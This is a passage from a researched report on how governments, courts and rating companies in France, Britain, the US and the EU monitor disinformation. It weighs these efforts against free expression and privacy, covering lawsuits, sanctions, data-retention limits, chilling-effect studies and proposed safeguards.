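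Viginum operates under unusually specific limits on data. According to its *Rapport d’activité* (2025), its automated collection covers only public content on platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month in France. The agency publishes the full list of 16 platforms, which includes Facebook, Telegram, TikTok and three search engines. Analysts may collect posts that anyone with an account can see, but not private messages or posts in closed groups. They may not use facial recognition or voice identification, and they must delete the data within four months.

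The list contains no news sites. The second decree was evidently written with social media in mind, so it deals more directly with the accounts that spread a planted story than with the obscure site that published it. Viginum can still investigate sites by other means, as it did with the CGTN fronts. The four-month limit protects people whose posts the agency collected by mistake, but presumably makes it harder to compare a new operation with raw data from an old one.

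An ethics committee receives all of Viginum's analytical notes and regular information about its data collection, and publishes an annual report. At the end of 2024, its eight members included a chairman from the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), a member of the media regulator's board, and journalists from *Le Monde* and Agence France-Presse. According to Vie publique, a government information site, the government consulted parliamentary leaders of all parties and took account of comments from the CNIL and the Conseil d'État when defining the committee's role.

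The committee can make recommendations but has no veto. It is attached to SGDSN, the secretariat that runs Viginum, so much of the public evidence that Viginum respects its limits comes from within that secretariat.

In 2024 Viginum detected 259 "inauthentic phenomena" and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. The other 85, about a third, could still have been inauthentic, since domestic groups can also run fake accounts. These cases show that an agency may have to examine a lot of material with no known foreign link, even when its mandate covers only foreign operations.

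Viginum's role is to inform other authorities, who decide what to do, as the Sénat explained when the agency was new. After Viginum exposed the Pravda network, for example, the French, German and Polish foreign ministers denounced the operation together. During elections, the agency also passes information to the media regulator and the bodies that supervise the vote.

### Britain: domestic critics in government reports

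Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, which belonged to the ministry responsible for digital policy, began with much looser limits. During the pandemic, other government teams did similar work, including the Cabinet Office's Rapid Response Unit and the army's 77th Brigade. The Law Gazette describes the brigade as originally formed to conduct information warfare against hostile powers.

In January 2023 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth*, which presented evidence that these teams had recorded criticism of the government by people in Britain. The group made scores of freedom of information requests for the report, and dozens of people in public life used their right under data protection law to ask what the government held about them.

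Big Brother Watch's *Secretive Gov’t ‘disinformation units’ are monitoring our speech online* (2023) says that government units flagged social media posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court justice, and put Mark Johnson, the group's own advocacy manager, in a "disinformation" report for criticising government policy. A whistleblower from the 77th Brigade said that soldiers had analysed public feeling about the government's handling of the pandemic, although senior generals had denied that the brigade monitored the British public.

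The documents are strong evidence that domestic critics appeared in government reports, but weaker evidence that officials set out to watch those people. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, the government said the unit "monitors narratives, trends and attempts to artificially manipulate the information environment online". It said the unit did not monitor individuals, but that the material might "incidentally include personal data", such as names and account handles. As its legal basis, the government cited Article 6(1)(e) of data protection law, which permits processing necessary for a task in the public interest.

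Both accounts could be accurate. If officials search for a narrative, such as the view that lockdowns do more harm than good, they will find its most prominent advocates. A former judge who writes newspaper columns will then almost certainly appear in the results, even if nobody searched for his name. Viginum's first criterion might have prevented this, but the legal ground that the government cited would not have, because it does not require a link to a foreign state.

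The government later said in a fact sheet that the unit's purpose was to understand disinformation narratives and artificial manipulation. Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) replied that the unit's own reports went beyond those purposes. Independent review might have settled the matter, but the government refused to let Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examine the unit, and in December 2022 the committee complained of an "erosion of oversight" as a result.

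The government has since renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team. In mid-2024, Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* published the team's data protection policy and reported that government flags to social media platforms had fallen by 95 per cent since the 2023 investigation. The group credits its campaign for the drop. The end of the pandemic probably also reduced the number of posts that officials wanted removed, and the team may still be reading as many posts as before.

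### The United States: what *Murthy v. Missouri* decided

The Global Engagement Center had a foreign mission, but American critics accused it of helping to silence Americans. They saw it as part of a "censorship-industrial complex", in which officials, academics and technology companies supposedly worked together to suppress conservative speech. Type Investigations' *How Ideas of a Vast Censorship Network Moved From the Online Fringe* (2026) follows the theory from far-right blogs and podcasts into federal policy. Congress ended the center's funding in late 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025.

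In the best-known lawsuit about these accusations, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users claimed that the government had pressured platforms into removing posts about subjects such as COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In 2023 a district judge in Louisiana largely accepted their account and ordered many officials to stop. An appeals court upheld much of the order but narrowed it, and removed the State Department from it for lack of evidence.

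The Supreme Court reversed the order by six votes to three on 26 June 2024, as SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* records. It ruled on standing, the requirement that people who sue must have an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between officials' actions and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content. Jill Hines, an activist against COVID-19 restrictions, came closest to showing that the government had caused past restrictions on her posts, but could not show that the government was likely to do so again.

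The court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment right to free speech. Barrett did write that many of the district judge's factual findings "appear to be clearly erroneous". The ruling therefore weakens the evidence for a broad censorship campaign, but it doesn't establish that all the government's contacts with platforms were lawful.

The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana forbids the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening platforms with punishment to get protected speech removed. The ban lasts ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' posts on five platforms. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false and share information that the platform is free to ignore. If they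 break the rules, the judge can do little more than order them to retract what they said.

The parties agreed that settling did not mean admitting any allegation. Two of the original plaintiffs, the scientists Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, had already withdrawn because they had joined the federal health department, which they were suing. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that both sides wanted an official document that supported the censorship story (DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*). She has a stake in the matter because she is a defendant in a related lawsuit, but the text of the decree supports her narrower point that no court had found the allegations true.

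That related lawsuit ended in the defendants' favour on 24 November 2026, when the federal appeals court for Louisiana ruled that Hines lacked standing. She had sued Stanford University and others over the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that tracked false claims about the 2020 election and sometimes recommended action to platforms. The evidence included no communication between the project and Facebook about Hines, and in most cases the platforms "took no detectable action" on the project's recommendations, according to the opinion as quoted in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026).

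DiResta writes that the censorship theory has lost "in every court that has examined the evidence". This is an overstatement, because two courts accepted much of the theory in 2023, before the Supreme Court reversed them.

The Global Engagement Center also sent tips to the Stanford project. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, released documents that she presented as proof of "censorship-by-proxy", according to *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026). DiResta, who helped run the project, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that there were 15 relevant tips, of which 13 mentioned foreign state media, and that the project thought nine were worth raising with a platform. If these counts are right, the center played a small part in the project, and most of its tips concerned the foreign sources it was meant to monitor.

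### American lawsuits over site ratings

In a separate case, Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department over public money for organisations that rate news sites. NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) had rated the outlets as unreliable or risky, and the department's Global Engagement Center had supported both organisations.

The connection was indirect. NewsGuard said that none of the money it received from the State Department had paid for its ratings of American outlets. The plaintiffs replied that the center had still promoted those ratings through Disinfo Cloud, an online directory of tools. GDI had won $100,000 in a competition the center ran in 2021, and the plaintiffs argued that the prize had helped fund the organisation's work as a whole. According to The Federalist (2026), documents from the case showed that the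 center had regularly promoted both NewsGuard and GDI to technology companies and foreign governments.

The court let the case proceed but never decided whether a government that funds a company's foreign work is responsible for the company's domestic ratings. In April 2026 the State Department settled. It agreed not to use technology to knowingly "suppress, censor, demonetize, or downgrade" the protected speech of Americans or domestic outlets, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026). It also may not fund or promote tools intended for that purpose. In the headline of its announcement, the Justice Department called the censorship "alleged".

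This settlement restricts the State Department much more than the *Murthy* one restricts the health agencies. It runs until 31 January 2036 and requires the department to train staff and send the two outlets a letter each year about its compliance. DiResta notes that officials may still work with foreign governments on foreign threats and write internal assessments that touch on domestic speech incidentally. They may also use tools that establish where foreign content came from. The department could still help trace a planted story to a Russian server, but it would take a legal risk if it funded a tool that also scored American sites.

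Other federal offices closed or shrank without a settlement. In 2025 the administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and, in DiResta's account, "gutted" CISA's work on election security. Recorded Future, university researchers and the platforms can do some of this detection, but they can't replace an agency with access to classified intelligence.

### American monitoring for immigration enforcement

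The administration has meanwhile faced accusations of using AI to look for opinions it dislikes. On 16 October 2025, three labour unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in New York, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Their May 2026 complaint, available from the digital rights group EFF (2026), alleges that officials use automated tools to search the online posts of noncitizens legally in the country. The unions say the government focuses on visa holders and permanent residents at universities and threatens them with immigration enforcement because of their views.

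According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*, the alleged program grew out of "Catch and Revoke", a March 2025 State Department initiative to cancel the visas of students it accused of supporting Hamas. A "Tiger Team" of Homeland Security analysts then reportedly compiled records on people who had spoken at or about campus protests over Palestine.

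These are allegations, and the government disputes the unions' standing to sue, the same obstacle the plaintiffs faced in *Murthy*. The parties were still arguing about it in May 2026, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that a lack of standing had already defeated two documentary film organisations' challenge to a rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts. Whichever party is in power, people who suspect that a government program monitors them often can't prove what it did to them.

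If the unions are right, this monitoring looks for opinions that people post under their own names, whereas an investigator of a planted story tries to find out who wrote it and whether someone hid the source. Both could use the same software, because a model that recognises support for a Russian narrative can also recognise support for a protest.

The State Department has also used visas against people who study disinformation. In May 2025 it told consular officers to look for applicants who had worked on content moderation or related subjects. In December it extended the policy to permanent residents, who could face deportation, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued, and Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the policy. He thought it probably discriminated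 by viewpoint because it mainly affected people who favoured more moderation, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*. Researchers who trace planted stories often work across borders, so such a policy can discourage their work even when no rule forbids it.

### The European Union: exposure, bans and data access

The EEAS began this work in 2015, when EU leaders asked for a response to Russian disinformation. Its staff run EUvsDisinfo, the database that wrongly listed Dutch articles. They now call their subject "foreign information manipulation and interference" and define it as manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, which need not be illegal or involve false content. This definition is broader than Viginum's, which requires inaccurate or misleading content, and it could cover the Podesta emails.

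The EEAS can expose an outlet but can't ban it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, can ban one through sanctions if every government agrees. In March 2022 it banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik, including through internet providers and video platforms. In February 2025 it extended the ban to eight more outlets, including the websites News Front and SouthFront.

An outlet under sanctions gets a published decision with reasons and can challenge it in court. RT France challenged its ban and lost in July 2022. The EU's General Court held that the ban was lawful and proportionate, partly because it was temporary and left RT free to do other work, such as research and interviews.

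The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to platform data that they lack in most other places. Under Article 40, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualified researchers use their public data to study risks to society, such as threats to elections. Researchers at universities and other recognised research organisations can also request non-public data by applying to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need what they ask for. The detailed procedure for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

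Such data could show how many real people saw a planted story, which public view counts can't. But the law imposes this duty only on very large platforms and search engines, so researchers can't use it to demand a fake newspaper's records. Platforms also resist sharing data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

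### Rating companies and advertising income

A private company needs no special legal authority to call a news site unreliable, but its ratings can do serious harm through advertising. Large agencies use automated systems to buy ad space on thousands of sites, and exclusion lists to avoid those that might embarrass their clients. A site on a widely used list can lose income from many advertisers at once, perhaps without learning why.

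The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency, has made exclusion lists a central issue. In April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three of the largest advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC alleges that since 2018 the advertising agencies had illegally agreed on common standards, including a "Brand Safety Floor" that targeted misinformation. According to the FTC's *Dentsu Complaint*, this agreement denied advertising revenue to sites whose opinions the agencies' advisers disapproved of.

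PPC Land's *FTC sues WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over brand safety collusion* quotes some of the evidence. IPG, another large agency, allegedly told its rivals that it was "leveraging NewsGuard to avoid anything that scores red". Publicis allegedly said its clients could use NewsGuard through its "global exclusion list".

An advertiser may normally refuse to buy space on a site for almost any reason. A legal problem would arise if competing agencies had agreed to refuse together, because a publisher could not then turn to another agency. The messages that PPC Land quotes are relevant evidence because they show competitors discussing their practices, but the agencies settled before a court decided whether they had made an illegal agreement.

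The settlements forbid more than such an agreement. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the three agencies may not direct advertising according to views about the truth of news reporting or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. Even an agency acting alone would therefore need a client's request before it avoided a CopyCop site because its news was fabricated. Advertisers can still protect themselves, but only if they know the problem exists.

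Little independent evidence shows how much money sites lose because of poor ratings. The Federalist says that it and The Daily Wire lost advertising this way, but the settlement came before any court had tested that claim. A good study would compare a site's income before and after its rating changed with the income of similar sites whose ratings stayed the same, but publishers and agencies usually keep those figures private.

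### The government and NewsGuard

NewsGuard was a target before these settlements. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman of the FTC, accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. On 20 May 2025, under his leadership, the FTC demanded records on NewsGuard's ratings, methods, journalistic materials and communications since 2018. NewsGuard says it handed over more than 41,000 pages.

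The FTC then attached a condition to the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG that effectively stopped the new company from using NewsGuard. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* notes that the first draft did not contain this provision. Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, had asked the FTC to make the condition cover NewsGuard. Newsmax got much of what it wanted, though this doesn't prove that the FTC acted on its behalf.

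NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its journalism (complaint in FIRE's *NewsGuard v. FTC*, 2026). It cited Ferguson's remark that the FTC could use its powers to make publishers "do what we say". When the FTC refused to withdraw its demand, it denied that the demand was retaliation. It assumed for the sake of argument that some of NewsGuard's work was constitutionally protected, but found no sign that the demand would deter the company from speaking or that the company's speech had prompted it.

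In April the FTC dropped the demand, saying its settlements with the agencies had resolved the issue. A federal judge refused to suspend the merger condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that lawyers argued the appeal on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked NewsGuard what harm it had suffered.

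Media Matters, a progressive organisation, had more success against a similar demand. It had reported that advertisements on X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. In August 2025 a judge blocked the FTC's demand for its records, finding that the demand was probably retaliation (Chen and Moore (2025), in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). An appeals panel refused to suspend her order that October, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Won't Stay Injunction In Dispute With FTC* (2025).

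Companies that sell threat intelligence, such as Recorded Future and Graphika, attract less public scrutiny than site raters, partly because many of their reports go only to customers, who include governments. General laws on privacy, defamation and contracts apply to these companies, but they have no equivalent of Viginum's public list of platforms or its ethics committee. An outlet that appears only in a private report may never learn of the report or get the chance to correct a mistake in it.

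## Whether narrative monitoring can respect free expression and privacy

People who defend monitoring accept that it will sometimes harm an honest outlet or sweep up a lawful post. They think the alternative, leaving readers to be deceived by governments, is worse. Spelled out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. A state that secretly controls a news source wrongs its readers, even when the story is true.
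2. Investigators can find that control from public material.
3. They can tell it apart from independent people who hold the same view.
4. Exposure reduces the harm.
5. The benefit outweighs the burden on lawful speech.

The argument needs all five, though a premise that fails for one kind of monitoring may hold for another.

### What hidden control does to readers

Most readers can't check a foreign news report themselves, so they rely on what they know about the publisher. A true article about corruption in Kyiv means something different if a Russian contractor chose it and left out all contrary evidence. Operators who hide their role wrong their readers, even if every sentence is accurate, because readers can't take that selection into account.

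Silver City News gives its readers a false idea of who publishes it, which an unsigned pamphlet doesn't do. The premise is therefore strong for invented and impersonated newspapers, despite the objections that a fact is no less true because Moscow published it and that people have often had good reasons to write anonymously. It is much weaker for a site that simply doesn't mention its funding. The premise also applies to companies and domestic political parties, so a monitor that looks only for foreign states needs a further reason, such as that voters can't remove a foreign government.

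### The right to receive foreign propaganda

Readers may also want to receive the propaganda. In 1962 the US Congress ordered the Post Office to detain unsealed foreign mail that the Treasury classed as "communist political propaganda". Customs officers examined the mail at 10 or 11 screening points. The Post Office then sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless the addressee returned the card within 20 days. In 1963 it detained a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, who sued instead of returning the card. The Post Office took his lawsuit to mean that he wanted the propaganda and said it would stop detaining his mail.

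In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down without dissent. Justice William Douglas's opinion rested on the narrow ground that people had to ask the government in writing for their own mail. He expected this to deter them, especially teachers without tenure and anyone whose job depended on a security clearance. Justice William Brennan went further in a concurrence, arguing for a right to receive publications because a marketplace of ideas would be barren if it "had only sellers and no buyers". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners’ Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, *Lamont* was the first decision to protect listeners' rights independently of any speaker's.

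*Lamont* is a strong argument against blocking foreign propaganda but a weak one against exposing it. Lamont knew who published the *Peking Review*, whereas visitors to Actu Méridien did not know that CGTN ran it. Viginum disclosed this in its report and left the articles online. *Lamont* also leaves some room for stronger measures, because the government had expressly declined to claim that any large public interest justified the law. A government defending a similar law today would probably cite election interference.

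The case also shows a risk of keeping records on people. Until March 1965, the Post Office kept a list of people who had asked to receive communist propaganda. A monitor that stores the names of everyone who shares a link to a Pravda site is compiling a similar list, which will include people who shared the link to mock it.

European law protects this kind of reader much less. *Суд ЄС виніс рішення щодо розповсюдження контенту російської телекомпанії RT*, an article by Абрамович for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, reports an EU court ruling that the ban on RT's content can apply to people who distribute it, whether or not they do so commercially. A search for copies of RT articles may therefore find both a republisher in Ohio who is acting legally and one in Belgium who may be breaching sanctions.

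### Privacy in public posts

Public material is often enough to link fake sites to their operators, and certificates, advertising codes and publication times have done this for many sites. It is less reliable for identifying the people in charge, as the case against the GRU shows.

Collecting public material can also invade privacy. *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), a ruling by Belgium's privacy regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, concerns a study by EU DisinfoLab, the group that later exposed Doppelgänger. In July 2018, French Twitter was full of posts about a scandal involving Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Macron. EU DisinfoLab wanted to know whether a few hyperactive accounts had inflated the volume. It used data on 55,000 users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political communities.

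After critics demanded the evidence, EU DisinfoLab and a volunteer, Nicolas Vanderbiest, each put files of raw data online shortly before the study came out. Some files included short biographies in which users had mentioned their religion or sexual orientation. More than 240 people complained to the Belgian and French regulators.

The regulator held that public posts remain personal data, and that people who post on Twitter don't reasonably expect a third party to profile their politics. But it accepted that EU DisinfoLab did not have to notify each user before the study, because it was contributing to public debate as a journalist would and a warning could have compromised the work. The regulator did not accept that this justified releasing the raw data. It also said that profiling on this scale required a written risk assessment beforehand, even for journalism. It reprimanded both parties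 and fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200, keeping the fines low in view of the parties' size and how new the law was.

The privacy concern comes from combining posts. Software that sorts a thousand of a person's posts may reveal how she votes and whom she knows, even if each post alone reveals roughly what she meant it to. Studying a site's server and registration records raises much less concern because they contain little information about private people, and they are also the best public evidence of hidden control.

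### Judging conduct instead of opinion

Investigators who have only the text cannot tell a front from an independent person. EUvsDisinfo, for example, made an entry on *De Gelderlander*, which according to Poynter had reported what people said at a press conference. Peter Burger, who ran a Dutch fact-checking project, said that quoting someone without noting that his claims are false is everyday journalism, but that EUvsDisinfo treated it as spreading disinformation. Software that predicts a site's reliability from its political stances has a worse version of this fault, because an outlet could improve its score only by changing its politics, not by correcting a false article.

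The usual reply is that monitors should judge conduct (hidden ownership, fake identities and covert coordination), not opinions. Coordination should count only when it is covert, because open coordination, such as a union asking its members to post the same message, is ordinary politics and deceives nobody.

Whether claim and narrative matching can meet this standard depends on what investigators search for. The strength of a match as evidence is the ratio

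P(outlet publishes it | outlet is a front) / P(outlet publishes it | outlet is independent)

Suppose 90 per cent of fronts and 30 per cent of independent outlets have published the view that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia, a ratio of 3. If one outlet in 1,000 is a front, an outlet that has published this view has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of being one. Now suppose 60 per cent of fronts but only 0.1 per cent of independent outlets repeat the invented story about Ilona Marek's villa, a ratio of 600. An outlet that repeats the story has about a 38 per cent chance of being a front. These numbers are made up, but the contrast is realistic, because millions of people can reach the same opinion about sanctions, while almost nobody would independently invent the same story about a villa.

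Even in the second case, most matching outlets are independent and copied the story. Claim matching can therefore meet the standard if investigators start from a story they already know is planted and treat each match as a reason to look for evidence of conduct. Narrative matching can't meet it as a starting point, because it selects outlets by their views.

Choosing which outlets to investigate by the narratives they publish can be unfair, even if a later ownership check clears the innocent, as defenders of the practice could argue. A tax office that audited only the government's critics would be unfair even if every audit was accurate. Likewise, a monitor that searches only for pro-Russian narratives will never find the fronts on the other side. It could reduce this bias by running the same ownership checks on a random sample of outlets with other views and publishing both sets of results,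 though this would cost more.

Narrative matching is also easy to turn against domestic dissent, because an official only has to replace a question about sanctions with one about lockdowns. A tool that looks for shared certificates is harder to misuse this way, because people who agree about lockdowns rarely share a server. It could still unmask activists who run several sites, however. The law can forbid officials from redirecting these tools at domestic dissent, but the legal ground that Britain cited for its unit did not.

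### Whether exposure works

There is little direct evidence that exposing these operations reduces the harm, and whether it does depends on which harm is meant. Exposure seldom stops the operators. CopyCop and the Pravda network both continued after investigators described them.

Exposing a particular story may do more good. The Soviet Union backed away from its AIDS claims after the Americans confronted Gorbachev, and two chatbots later called the story of the burned Trump effigy false. Neither example is a controlled test. People who saw the original story may never see the correction, and a rebuttal can bring the story to people who would otherwise have missed it.

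Wrongly exposing an outlet can also damage the monitor. The Dutch interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, first supported EUvsDisinfo, but DutchNews (2018) reports that she backed down after most members of parliament voted to press for its abolition, on the grounds that government agencies should not police free speech. Even before its public retraction, the project had replaced the label "disinforming outlet" with one describing an outlet where disinformation had appeared. The new wording was fairer because it was a claim about an article rather than a newspaper's character.

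### How much monitoring deters lawful speech

*Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study about Hong Kong, uses the term "chilling effect" for cases where someone "withholds or falsifies discourse for fear of repercussion". It notes that very little large-scale research exists on how such fear changes political discussion online.

The best-known measurement of surveillance's chilling effect compares Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the surveillance programmes of America's National Security Agency. Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, took 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb", and analysed 32 months of traffic, totalling more than 81 million views. He fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline.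 *Recent research* (2017), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, puts the immediate drop at over 30 per cent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) puts it at nearly 30 per cent, and adds that traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive.

The study shows a change in what people read, which is better evidence than survey answers. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April had probably raised interest in terrorism before the leaks, so some of the later decline may have been a return to normal.

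An experiment can rule out such coincidences. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023. Each prompt included a news article, which had a 70 per cent chance of mentioning data collection. For example, one version of an article reported new abortion bans in American states, and the other reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because of those bans. Reading about data collection lowered participants' comfort with sharing an opinion on the topic by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered the odds that they felt comfortable searching for information by 13 per cent, and the odds that they felt comfortable disclosing personal information by 23 per cent.

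These effects are small and may not last. Participants who happened to receive more of the articles about data collection were not significantly less comfortable overall with sharing opinions or disclosing information, though they were less comfortable with searching. The articles raised the sense of being watched by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the effect on opinion sharing. Some of the discomfort may therefore have come from the articles' subjects, such as the prosecution of women, rather than from surveillance.

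Other studies have found little or no self-censorship. Maaß and colleagues, as summarised by Festic and colleagues, studied more than 7 million comments on ten German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. Deletions rose slightly, but the number and tone of comments showed no sign of self-censorship. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong in two waves and found no direct effect of the national security law on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear led them to do more to protect their privacy and to take part in politics more.

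Counting only the people who fall silent can miss those who keep communicating but change how they do it. Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, and the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that some had withdrawn from public life, while others had turned to encrypted messages or softened what they said. All had been targets of surveillance, so their accounts show how serious the effects can be but not how common they are.

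None of these studies measures how people react when a monitor tracks narratives on news sites. A programme that follows a few thousand outlets would presumably deter ordinary readers less than the NSA did, though it might deter the editors of small sites more. The benefit is just as uncertain, because researchers know very little about whether planted stories change beliefs. It is therefore plausible that the benefit outweighs the burden when investigating suspected fronts, since this affects few people. That is much harder to argue for a permanent scan of public posts, where even a small effect would reach millions.

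### Four cases

The first case is a columnist who independently reaches the same conclusion as the Kremlin, like the German commentator who called sanctions a boomerang. A monitor that judges narratives would flag him, but under the conduct standard a monitor should leave him alone unless someone secretly pays or directs him.

The European Union's sanctions on individuals show how serious the consequences can be. On 15 December 2025, the Council of the European Union sanctioned Jacques Baud, a former Swiss colonel who comments on the war in Ukraine. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU Sanctions against Jacques Baud* (2026), the listing freezes his assets, bars anyone from supporting him financially and effectively strands him in Brussels, where he lives. The Council described him as a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and a "mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda", and cited his theory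 that Ukraine had orchestrated its own invasion.

The theory is absurd, but he put it forward openly, on television and under his own name. The *Open Letter on EU Sanctions and Fundamental Rights*, a partisan appeal on his behalf, complains that the Council cited no identifiable sources or verifiable facts. If the Council has evidence that he was paid or directed, it should have given that as its published reason.

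Xenia Fedorova's case is less clear. When the Council sanctioned her in September 2026, it cited her past role running RT France. But *EU sanctions media figure for Russian manipulation in war narratives* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Council also cited narratives she later spread in French media, where her former job was publicly known.

The conduct standard could wrongly flag an exile newspaper. Such a paper may hide its owner and its reporters' names, and publish copies of its site at several addresses to get round censorship. CopyCop also does these things. The difference is whether the concealment misleads readers about who controls the paper or only protects its staff from the police at home. A monitor can't learn this from registration records, but it could let the editors identify themselves in confidence to an independent reviewer, who would confirm that they exist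 and that no government secretly directs them. An exile paper that secretly took orders from a friendly government would fail the same test, even if its cause were sympathetic.

A monitor may correctly flag a small site that has done nothing wrong, because the site republished a planted story without knowing it was planted. Such stories spread within days, so the monitor should publish what it knows about the story at once, but it should write to the site's editor before saying anything about the site. If the editor corrects the article, the monitor should not list the site as a suspect.

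The last case is a front that belongs to the monitor's own government, such as the fake independent media that covertly promoted American interests in Central Asia. Readers there were deceived in the same way as readers of Silver City News. An agency such as Viginum has no authority to look for its own government's fronts, and few officials would ask for that authority. People outside government therefore need to be able to do this work, as the researchers who exposed the American accounts did. Otherwise, the conduct standard will apply only to foreign governments.

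### What safeguards prevent and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking outlets, not readers | A register of people who read or share disfavoured material | Misses accounts that spread a story; a one-person blog is both an outlet and a person |
| Short retention | Use of old, lawful posts in later inquiries | Makes slow operations harder to trace |
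| Human review | Some mistakes about irony, quotation and translation | Staff time; reviewers may defer to the software |
| Notice and appeal | Errors that follow an outlet for years | Delay, and a warning to real operators |
| Published error rates | Misplaced confidence in a tool | Large samples checked by hand in each language |
| Outside audit | Monitors who grade their own work | More people with access to personal data |
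| Separating detection from punishment | Loss of income or liberty because of a flag | A slower response to real operations |

Some of these safeguards conflict. EU DisinfoLab published its raw data so that critics could check its work, but this also exposed thousands of people. The Hamilton 68 list was kept secret, so critics could not check it. The Belgian regulator's ruling points to a workable compromise. A monitor can delete irrelevant details such as biographies, replace names with codes and share the remaining data only with named reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

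Deleting data quickly can also leave an accused outlet without the evidence it needs to appeal. A monitor could keep the material behind each published accusation until the appeal deadline has passed and delete everything else within months. Notifying a site's operators may prompt them to destroy evidence, but an investigator can manage that risk by first saving copies of the site in a public web archive.

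A right of appeal is only useful to people who can exercise it. Lead Stories reports that EUvsDisinfo publicly retracted its claims after the three Dutch publishers had sued and parliament had passed its motion. A small site in Burkina Faso could not count on a lawsuit or a parliamentary motion. People can also lose the right to appeal by missing a deadline. In March 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by Xavier Moreau, another person under the Russia sanctions, because he had filed it too late (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*).

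Tracking only outlets and separating detection from punishment would prevent the most serious harms described here, and neither requires better software. Burger argued that monitors should be independent of governments because an EU office was "much too close to the policymakers", though governments could fund them if necessary. Independence would not be enough if officials or advertisers treated a monitor's flag as proof. Before freezing someone's assets, a government should have to establish for itself that there was secret payment, direction or a false identity, using evidence that the accused person can see and contest.
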